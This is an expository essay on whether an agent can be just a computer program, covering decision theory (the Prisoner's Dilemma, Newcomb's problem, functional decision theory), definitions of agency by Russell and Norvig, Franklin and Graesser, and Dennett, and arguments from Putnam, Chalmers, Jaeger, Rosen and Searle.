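# Whether an agent can be just a computer program, and how precisely programs can predict each other

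## Programs, agents and games in which players predict each other

Decision theory studies how an individual should choose, and game theory studies how individuals choose when the result for each depends on the others. In both fields, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Many theorists treat the agent as a computer program, a finite text of instructions that a computer can carry out. This is useful because anyone who has the program's text can read, copy or run it, and so may find out what the agent will do before it acts.

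The idea appears most plainly in discussions of acausal trade, an exchange between two agents who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The exchange depends only on these predictions, not on promises, reputation or threats.

*If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?*, a post from about 2012 on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure with two agents, P and Q. P simulates or otherwise analyses Q and learns that Q does something P wants, and that Q can analyse P well enough to know that P returns the favour. A confused reader asked whether humanity was supposed to simulate agents who would simulate humanity. The reply was that this was not quite right, and that humans should give another agent what it wants if that agent would, in other conditions, give humans what they want. The reply added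 that an agent here "is just a computer program, an algorithm", and that giving it what it wants may simply mean running it. The questioner objected that two agents so far apart have no reason to think themselves alike enough to cooperate, and that if they could check on each other, "acausal" would be the wrong word.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagined two perfect software copies facing the same decision and held that, barring a computer malfunction, logic alone guarantees that they make the same choice. A reader asked whether this still holds given quantum randomness. Carlsmith answered with the example of two good calculators, which return the same sum whatever their particles do.

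These exchanges mix three questions that need separate answers:

- Is a program enough for agency, or does an agent need something that no text of instructions supplies?
- Does a physical machine reliably do what its program prescribes?
- Can another agent work out the result, and do so early enough to act on it?

Answering yes to any one of these three questions leaves the other two open. A flawless machine can run a program that nobody would call an agent, or one that is too long or too well hidden for anyone to predict. Humans might also be agents without being programs, in which case the tools for predicting programs would not apply to them.

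### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the work on agents who predict each other uses one small game. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. With the points in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the results are as follows, with the first player's points first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
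| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the "temptation" to defect, the 3 the "reward" for joint cooperation, the 1 the "punishment" for joint defection and the 0 the "sucker's" payoff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any four payoffs in that order of size produce the same dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor offers each of two accomplices a deal for confessing, and confessing counts as defection.

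If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can rise from 3 to 5 by defecting. The outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting.

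Prediction is useless in the plain prisoner's dilemma, because a player who knew the other's move for certain would defect whichever it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument assumes only that each player knows their own payoffs, and nothing about what the other player is like. Prediction starts to matter when the players' moves are linked, either because one player has predicted the other's move or because the same kind of reasoning produces both.

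### A player in five lines

A program that plays the game can be very short:

```
1  read a and b
2  c = 3 × a + 0 × (1 − a)
3  d = 5 × b + 1 × (1 − b)
4  if c is greater than d, print "cooperate"
5  otherwise, print "defect"
```

Here *a* is the chance that the other player cooperates if this one cooperates, and *b* is the chance that the other player cooperates if this one defects. Lines 2 and 3 compute the expected payoff of each move, which is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their chances. Line 4 picks cooperation if its expected payoff is higher.

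The five lines are the program's *source code*, and the two numbers are its *inputs*. A *run* is one physical execution of the program on a particular machine with particular inputs, so a thousand computers can produce a thousand runs of the same program. Given 0.5 and 0.5, the program computes 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and prints "defect". Given 1 and 0, it computes 3 and 1, and prints "cooperate". A system is *deterministic* when its present state and inputs allow only one next state. The program as written is deterministic because no step involves chance, but whether a particular machine is deterministic depends on physics.

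A program is *predictable* if some predictor, a person or another program, can work out its behaviour before it happens. One way to predict the five-line program is to run a copy of it on the same inputs, which is what *simulation* means here. Another is to use algebra. Since *c* is 3*a* and *d* is 1 + 4*b*, the program cooperates exactly when 3*a* is greater than 1 + 4*b*. If the two inputs are equal, this never happens, because 3*a* cannot exceed 1 + 4*a* when *a* is a probability. A predictor who knows only that the inputs are equal can therefore work out that the program will not cooperate, without running it.

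Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting a program's output reliably. Someone who has a deterministic program's source code but not its inputs may be unable to predict what it will print, and someone who has both but uses a slower computer may get the answer too late. If the program is changed to print the wrong word at random once in a thousand runs, it is no longer deterministic, but a predictor who ignores the randomness will still be right 999 times out of a thousand.

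This program is an agent by the loose definition, since it takes in information and selects one of two actions. Few people would be satisfied with that definition, and the stricter ones exist partly to exclude such programs.

The philosopher David Gauthier asked how the Prisoner's Dilemma changes if players are transparent, meaning that others can see their intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but we predict one another well enough to count as "translucent", and a firm or country that has to deliberate in public may be more transparent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that seeing a player's intention may not be a reason to expect the player to carry it out when there is some benefit in ignoring it.

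The philosopher Peter Danielson changed the task from playing the game to designing players that would do well against many likely opponents. A strategy such as "cooperate if the other would cooperate in return" is then a fixed procedure that defines the player, so the player cannot reconsider it later. In the encyclopedia's summary of this approach, an agent "is simply a computer program", which may contain lines allowing other programs to read and execute it. The same idea underlies program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs before it picks an action.

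Danielson assumes that the players are programs and then asks how such players fare. This does not show that people or firms are programs, so the results apply to other agents only as far as those agents resemble fixed, readable procedures.

### Newcomb's problem

The second standard case, Newcomb's problem, has a single chooser and a predictor. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophers and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor, which has an excellent record with such choices, has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the chooser would take both.

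From one point of view, the case for taking both boxes looks unanswerable. The prediction has already been made, and whatever the opaque box contains, both boxes together contain $1,000 more. In Carlsmith's example, if the chance that the opaque box is full is 1% whatever one does, taking one box is worth $10,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. The difference is $1,000 at any other percentage too. This is the reasoning of *causal decision theory*, which ranks actions by what they cause.

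*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it had performed them. Someone who takes only the opaque box can expect about a million, because the predictor almost certainly foresaw that choice, while someone who takes both boxes can expect about a thousand.

The dispute is old and shows little sign of ending. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if they are so rational. Two-boxers reply that the predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly, and that two-boxers make the best of the options they get.

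Causal and evidential decision theorists accept the arithmetic in the five-line program but disagree about which probabilities to enter. The program decides Newcomb's problem if we replace the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 with 1,000,000, 0, 1,001,000 and 1,000, and let *a* be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes only that box, and *b* the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. A causal theorist enters the same number for *a* and *b*, because the choice cannot change the box's contents, and the program takes both boxes. An evidential theorist enters a number close to 1 for *a* and close to 0 for *b*, and the program takes only the opaque box.

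The same five lines handle both games because the games have a similar structure. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Each prisoner's million therefore depends on the other's decision, which the prisoner cannot influence but which may well match their own. A prediction plays the same role in Newcomb's problem.

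To close the gap, Lewis loosens the requirements for a prediction. It can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to form a belief about the chooser, as long as some process takes place whose outcome *could* justify a prediction. He thinks the best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the chooser, putting it in a replica of the predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or a pattern of beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as the fellow prisoner. The puzzle arises even if the replica is rather poor.

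Lewis still rejected cooperation. He would take the thousand in both problems, however alike the two prisoners were, because taking it would not affect whether he got his million. Not everyone agrees that the two problems are the same. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked asymmetries in what the parties know.

Acausal trade needs *mutual prediction*, in which two players each base their move on a forecast of the other's, so each has to forecast a choice that itself depends on a forecast. Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor fills the box by a fixed rule and does not need to guess what anyone expects of it.

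### Why a copy is the simplest case

Predicting another agent normally takes some theory of how that agent works, but a deterministic agent needs no such theory to predict an exact copy of itself that receives the same inputs. Carlsmith describes a deterministic AI system that cares only about money for itself. The authorities copy it perfectly, place the copy far away and give both systems identical inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. They are so far apart that not even light could carry news of one system's choice to the other before it chooses.

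Causal decision theory recommends taking the thousand, by the same calculation as before. If one is 99% sure that the copy will defect, defecting is worth $11,000 and cooperating $10,000. Carlsmith objects that a cooperator should expect a million dollars, not $10,000, because the copy does whatever the original does and the two cannot choose differently. He illustrates this by giving each a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, and neither can make the boards differ by acting on a whim or trying to outwit the other.

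Identical players are guaranteed to make the same choice, but not to cooperate. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader named Charles He argued that two identical, self-interested players of the kind taught in economics courses will both defect, even if they are identical down to the last molecule. The five-line program partly supports him. Two copies that both receive 0.5 and 0.5 both defect, but two copies that both receive 1 and 0 both cooperate, and each estimates the other correctly. The outcome depends on how the copies think their moves are linked, and Charles He's players, as he describes them, give that link no weight.

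Another commenter, irving, wrote that each twin can perfectly predict the other's action conditional on its own, and that causal decision theory applies only where other agents cannot make such predictions. In irving's view, the theory applies in most ordinary situations because something has to happen to create an exception, and in the twins' case somebody deliberately built them. Carlsmith agreed that how often real exceptions occur is an empirical question.

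## What a program must do to count as an agent

The loosest definition in wide use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they call an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, and a robot has cameras and motors. A program senses by receiving keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by displaying information, writing files and sending packets.

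Russell and Norvig describe behaviour with an *agent function*, which assigns an action to every possible history of inputs. The *agent program* produces that behaviour on a physical machine. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It sucks up the dirt if there is any and otherwise moves to the other square. A table of every history it might encounter grows without limit, but the program takes three lines. For chess, the table would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. A predictor therefore can't look up a chess program's behaviour in a complete table and needs the program or some other shortcut.

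In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that Russell and Norvig's definition counts every program as an agent. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then reading input is sensing and producing output is acting. Their test case is a payroll program, which nobody had thought of as an agent but which meets the definition, as do a thermostat, a spell checker, a chess program and a person.

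Russell and Norvig more or less accept that their definition of an agent is very broad. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They mean the word as a tool for analysing systems, not as a strict division between agents and everything else. That is reasonable for engineers, but less helpful to someone asking whether an agent can be just a program, because if even a calculator can be viewed as an agent, the answer is trivially yes.

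### Franklin and Graesser's conditions

Researchers had already proposed many narrower definitions, and Franklin and Graesser collected about ten. Pattie Maes of MIT required goals and a complex, changing environment. A group at Apple required persistence. IBM required "some degree of independence" from the user, and Franklin and Graesser asked whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day would be independent enough. José Brustoloni required action in the real world, which excludes all software. Requiring an agent to produce and maintain itself also excludes all software.

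Franklin and Graesser's own definition has five conditions:

1. The system is in an environment and is part of it. A robot whose only sense is vision stops being an agent in a dark room.
2. It senses that environment and acts on it, and nobody has to feed it input or interpret its output.
3. It does this over a period of time.
4. It pursues its own agenda, which may come from evolution or from a designer.
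5. Its actions affect what it senses later.

The payroll program fails the third and fifth conditions. It runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again, and its output does not normally change what it reads next time. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, added that the user is the one who acts, using the program as a carpenter uses a hammer.

A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, and so does a bacterium. The thermostat's environment is a single variable, the temperature. It repeatedly senses the temperature and switches the boiler on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. According to Franklin, its agenda is a single drive to stay within a range, which its makers wired in. Franklin and Graesser admit that counting a thermostat as an agent is odd, but say that strange things happen at the extremes of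 any definition.

Franklin and Graesser say a spell checker that checks a document on request is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. But one that watches a person type and corrects on the fly "might well be an agent". They do not discuss chess programs, but their conditions divide these in the same way. A program that analyses one position and stops resembles the payroll program. A program that plays a whole game keeps facing positions that its own moves helped to produce, so it counts as an agent if winning can be considered its own agenda.

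Whether a program is an agent in this sense therefore depends on how someone sets it up as well as on its code. Suppose a company leaves its payroll program running all year and has it check the bank balance before each payment. Each payment lowers the balance that the program reads next, so the program now meets the two conditions it failed before, although most of its code is unchanged. Similarly, the five-line player of the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an agent if it runs once on two given numbers, but it probably is one if it plays a hundred rounds and re-estimates *a* and *b* from the other player's replies.

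The fourth condition, that an agent pursues its own agenda, is the weakest part of the definition. If keeping a room at 20 degrees is the thermostat's own agenda, it is hard to see why paying the staff correctly is not the payroll program's own agenda. Franklin's comparison with a hammer assumes the answer. The third and fifth conditions mostly determine what counts as an agent, and an observer can check both without deciding whose agenda is being pursued.

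Russell and Norvig use "autonomous" in a more demanding sense, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge and not on what it perceives. They give the example of the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and then goes inside to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp meets all five of Franklin and Graesser's conditions but never learns that its plan is failing. A definition that required learning would exclude both the wasp and the thermostat, but not programs that learn.

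### The intentional stance

While Franklin and Graesser look at how a system is connected to its surroundings, the philosopher Daniel Dennett looks at how an observer can best predict it. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies. The first, the *physical stance*, is to work out what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. The second, the *design stance*, is to ignore the material and assume that the object will work as designed. Almost anyone can use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

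Taking the *intentional stance* toward an object means treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works on a chess computer, which will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the opponent can ignore the rest without seeing the program's code.

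Dennett holds that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. This seems to count too many things as having beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and computers, the strategy gives predictions that we often could not get in any other practical way.

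That reply leads to another objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick. Martians with perfect physics could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are bad at physics. Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move, but they miss a real pattern if they do not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success is a "perfectly objective" matter.

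Dennett counts the thermostat as an agent, but only as a degenerate case. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but the same device connected to other parts could regulate a water tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its states to heat in particular. If it were given eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition would make it harder to find anything else the device could be controlling, and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat. On this view, agency comes in degrees. The payroll program and the spell checker belong near the bottom, because anyone who knows what they are for can predict them from the design stance.

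### Players in games

Game theorists require only that a player have preferences over the outcomes and a rule for choosing. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need a body, a history or a future. The five-line program meets both requirements, since the payoffs in lines 2 and 3 are its preferences and line 4 is its rule. But Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes it because it makes one choice and stops.

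Without some restriction, this thin notion is as permissive as Russell and Norvig's, since one can say that any object prefers whatever it does. Russell and Norvig suggest a restriction when they ask whether a taxi driver has to treat another vehicle as an agent or can treat it like leaves blowing in the wind. The test is whether the other vehicle's behaviour is *best described* as maximising some measure whose value depends on what the driver does. A chess opponent passes because its measure goes up as the player's goes down. The temperature a thermostat controls may depend on whether someone opens a window, but the thermostat fails the test because a simple switching rule describes its behaviour just as well as maximisation does.

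The table applies the four notions to the same cases. Some verdicts are the authors' own, and the others follow from their definitions.

| | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Dennett | Player in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Yes | No | Barely, if at all | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| Spell checker that corrects as one types | Yes | Probably | Barely | No |
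| Five-line player, run once | Yes | No | Barely | Yes |
| Chess program during a game | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The algorithm as the agent

Some decision theorists take the thin notion further and identify the agent with its rule for choosing. In discussions of acausal trade, this appears as a search over programs. Take every possible string of LISP, a programming language, and ask which one would earn the most for a given utility function *U*, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. If *P*(*e*) is the probability that the program runs in environment *e*, the best program is the *p* that maximises

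Σ *P*(*e*) × *U*(*p*, *e*)

where the sum covers all environments. Suppose one utility function values time and another values space, and a program for either may end up in a universe rich in the wrong resource. A program for the first function can do little for itself in a universe with plenty of space, but it could do a lot for the second. If the best program for each function is one that helps the other in such cases, the two trade without ever meeting. *Updateless decision theory* takes a similar view of ordinary choices. An agent does what the best program would do, judged across all the situations in which it might have found itself.

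In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Such an agent cooperates with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it reasons that both players will reach the same conclusion.

Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperation, but the theories disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The usual version of evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend smoking, and they also recommend taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The cases differ because Newcomb's predictor has a model of the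 agent's decision function, so a different decision would have meant a different prediction, while the lesion has no such model. In the five-line program, a functional decision theorist enters different numbers for *a* and *b* only if something else is computing or modelling the same function.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators, as Carlsmith did with two copies. They note that working calculators give the same answer to the same problem even if their designs differ. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

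An agent using functional decision theory must imagine that a mathematical function gives a different output from the one it actually gives, which is like imagining a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that even the theory's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

### Texts, runs and functions

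A program senses nothing and does nothing until it runs, so Franklin and Graesser's definition can apply only to a run, which has surroundings and lasts for some time. Functional decision theorists instead treat the agent as a function, which has no location and can be computed by any number of runs. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, conclude that someone who controls the output of her own algorithm also controls the output of her twin's, because it is the same algorithm. A reply to Carlsmith, *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, goes further and holds that if an algorithm runs in many places, there is no additional fact about which run is really "you".

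A program is also different from the function it computes. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. They compute the same function with very different programs. Knowing the function is enough to predict the output, but not to tell how long the answer will take or whether the machine is thinking about primes.

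All of this assumes that there is a fact about which program a physical object is running, and several philosophers have denied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem with a rock in the morning sun, which warms through four temperatures, one degree at a time. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock has gone through 0, 1, 0, 1, as a machine that alternates between two states would. Hilary Putnam generalised the argument in 1988. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, so we can divide seven minutes of its history into seven stages and group them to match any sequence of states. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object runs every *finite-state automaton* without inputs, which is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows each.

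Chalmers found two faults in this argument. First, the rock's first state does not reliably lead to its second, because the rock would not have warmed on schedule if a cloud had covered the sun. Second, an automaton's rules usually cover states that it never enters on a particular run, but Putnam matched only one *trace*, the sequence of states in a single run, and left out what the machine would have done otherwise.

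Chalmers then showed that both faults are easy to repair. Take an object that contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of clock states, and one can label these sequences to cover every state of the automaton. So a rock with a clock and a dial does run every automaton without inputs. Chalmers attributes this to the automata themselves, which go through a fixed sequence of states and never branch. The method fails for automata with inputs, because the clock runs the same way whatever the input is. But if the object also records all its inputs, it runs any automaton whose outputs match its own. A machine that always outputs zero would then count as testing for primes, if it had a dial and a record of its inputs.

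Chalmers' solution is to require that the program's state consist of several components, each in its own region of the object. Each component must change as the program prescribes for every combination of the others. In theory, an object could still meet this condition without really running the program, but with three components it would have to triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger. No realistic object could do this, so rocks do not run chess programs. Chalmers concedes that an object that large would still wrongly count as running the program, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

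Other philosophers favor a *mechanistic* account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, only a mechanism with the function of computing can compute. This account has the advantage of allowing for computing errors. If any causal process counts as a computation, a broken calculator is correctly computing some other function. The dispute continues, and Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, describes the difference between a laptop and a rock as harder to justify than one would expect.

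In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the problem to argue against functional decision theory. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite there. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact settles whether the algorithms are the same, and therefore that there is no fact about whether a predictor is running one's own algorithm.

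This is a serious problem for a theory in which people should act on the answer, but it matters less for prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting have different payoffs, and relabelling them does not change those payoffs. A predictor can check whether its model does the same thing as the agent on the same inputs, including inputs the agent has not yet received. A rock with well-chosen labels does not help with prediction, because choosing the labels requires already knowing the program's states.

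Some programs are therefore agents under every definition here that does not exclude software outright. A chess program in the middle of a game is the clearest case, and a person is more of an agent than it is, but only in degree. Most programs are more like the payroll program, which is an agent only under a definition loose enough to include a pocket calculator.

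## Arguments that agency needs more than a program

A chess program playing a game meets every definition in the previous section that allows for software. Some biologists and philosophers reply that those definitions leave out what makes something an agent. They have proposed four things that a program lacks: a body it produces for itself, an understanding of the symbols it handles, a kind of reasoning no computer could carry out, and choices that nothing settles in advance.

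These proposals make it easy to confuse whether something that lacks the proposed ingredient deserves to be called an agent with whether the lack would change how it behaves. The second question is the one that matters to someone trying to predict it.

### Self-production

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only living things are agents and that the term "AI agent" is a misnomer. His main argument is roughly this:

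1. A true agent pursues goals of its own.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own, and its first goal is to stay alive.
3. An algorithm does not make or maintain itself. People supply its instructions, its goals and the machine it runs on.
4. Therefore an algorithm is not a true agent.

Biologists call this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*. Jaeger's example is a single free-living cell, whose metabolism produces proteins, lipids and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell maintains this composition by moving substances through a membrane made of those same proteins and lipids. Each part of the process depends on the others, and all of it stops if the cell stops doing work. An algorithm does no work to persist. Someone can erase it and reload a stored copy years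 later, and it will run as before. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues add in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish or at least be damaged.

The second premise is the hardest to defend. Natural selection gave cells their drive to stay alive, and selection is as external to an individual cell as the engineer who sets a thermostat's target temperature is to the thermostat. Jaeger can answer that the cell's own activity keeps it in existence, so failure is bad for the cell, while a thermostat is no worse off in a cold room. This difference is real, but it is not obvious that choosing between actions requires having something to lose. People also pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives, and treats suicide as a curious exception.

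Some researchers who share much of Jaeger's outlook draw a less sharp line between organisms and machines. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish four conditions that people often conflate: regenerating one's own parts, keeping oneself viable, acting in anticipation of possible futures, and changing what futures are possible. They use "agency" only for the third. They agree that an organism's purpose comes from within and a hammer's from its user, but do not think this difference is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

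Other authors weaken the requirement enough that a program might meet it. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on agents built on language models, counts an agent as having life-like autonomy if its own activity contributes to its continued existence. A program that earned money and paid for its own server would seem to qualify. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) discusses an argument by Villalobos about the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He argues that even this machine can determine its own behaviour, because its parts form closed feedback loops. But neither feedback loops nor paying for a server builds the machine's parts. Jaeger could accept both examples and say they show only behavioural autonomy, which a dishwasher on a timer also has.

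### The large world

Jaeger also makes a claim about behaviour. He writes that living things can act and evolve in ways that are "not foreseeable, even in principle", and one of his reasons concerns the problems they face:

1. An organism lives in a "large world", where it must work out which features of a situation matter before it can choose what to do.
2. No algorithm can do this in general. It would have to search for the relevant features, and to set up the search it would already have to know what was relevant.
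3. Therefore organisms do something that no algorithm can do.

In Jaeger's view, an algorithm operates in a "small world" in which someone has already fixed all the variables and rules. For example, a chess program never has to determine whether the colour of the table matters, because that colour isn't one of its variables.

Jaeger and colleagues' simplest example counts against their argument. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins, which they count as a basic case of working out what is relevant. They also say its responses are "evolved habits" with very little flexibility that came from trial and error over countless generations. A short program could follow the same rule. The bacterium avoids an endless search for what is relevant because it inherited an answer, much as a program gets one from a programmer.

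Jaeger and colleagues have a better case about evolution as a whole. They argue that nobody could list all its possibilities in advance, because new species create new opportunities for other species. This may be true, but it concerns lineages over long periods, whereas someone predicting a single choice is usually dealing with an agent whose habits already exist. *Closing the Loop* (2024), which is sympathetic to Jaeger and colleagues, also objects that they consider only Turing-style computation and ignore unconventional kinds.

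### Can a program reproduce a living system?

Jaeger's other reason for thinking that organisms outrun algorithms comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen described an organism with three equations:

*B* = *f*(*A*)

*f* = Φ(*B*)

Φ = *B*(*f*)

Here *A* is the food and *B* is what metabolism makes from it. The function *f* stands for the enzymes and other structures that convert *A* into *B*, and Φ for the process that replaces those structures as they wear out. In the last equation, the products of metabolism act as a process that renews Φ. The food comes from outside, but the organism itself makes *f*, Φ and whatever renews Φ. Rosen called this *closure to efficient causation* and argued that no computer program could fully model it.

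The equations look paradoxical because *B* is a product in one line and a process in another. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

*f* = ((*f*(*A*))(*f*))(*f*(*A*)),

which defines *f* in terms of itself. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, replied that programmers handle such definitions all the time. They used the *lambda calculus*, a notation for functions that can express everything a computer can compute. In its simplest version, any expression can serve as a function, an input or a result. It also contains an operator Y such that, for any expression *M*,

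Y*M* = *M*(Y*M*).

If a circular definition has the form *f* = *M*(*f*), then Y*M* satisfies it. Rosen's loop has this form, so it can be written as a program.

Mossio and his co-authors claim only that a computer can *simulate* the causal structure of an organism. They accept that a computer does not have this structure, because no computer produces its own hardware by running.

Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, ran such a simulation, treating *A*, *B*, *f* and Φ as four kinds of molecule. With one choice of reaction rates, the system settled into a steady state with about 1,000 molecules of *A*, 577 of Φ, 495 of *B* and 286 of *f*. With other rates, a run could "die" partway through, with no further reactions. Because the simulation involved chance, runs with the same starting conditions could survive or die. Gatherer and Galpin did not claim to have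 refuted Rosen, and noted that his defenders usually answer such attempts by saying the translation has changed the system. They also noted that critics had accused Mossio and colleagues of leaving out a crucial component.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that Rosen was right if a computation must finish to count as one, because the lambda-calculus program never finishes. But a program that never stops can still report the state of a simulated cell at any given time, which is all a predictor needs. Jaeger cannot use this objection, because his definition of an algorithm does not require halting.

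Rosen's starting point is also in doubt. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) points out that closure does not follow from his equations and is a hypothesis to test on actual organisms. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as timeless and independent of their material. Many people who cite Rosen think that life is neither. Because Rosen's proof is still contested, it is weak evidence that organisms do things no program could reproduce.

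### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program answers no when asked whether the man ate it, although the story does not say so.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He also has rules in English for matching some Chinese characters with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to decide which characters to pass back. Without his knowing it, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and what he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. Applied to agency, the argument is as follows:

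1. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. That person would still understand no Chinese.
3. Nothing else in the room would understand Chinese either.
4. So carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.
5. An agent must understand what its choices are about.
6. So carrying out a program is not enough for agency.

Searle himself argued for the conclusion about understanding, and the last two lines extend it. In his view the brain is a machine that thinks, so another machine, even a nonliving one, could think if it had the same causal powers. He denied only that running the right program would be enough.

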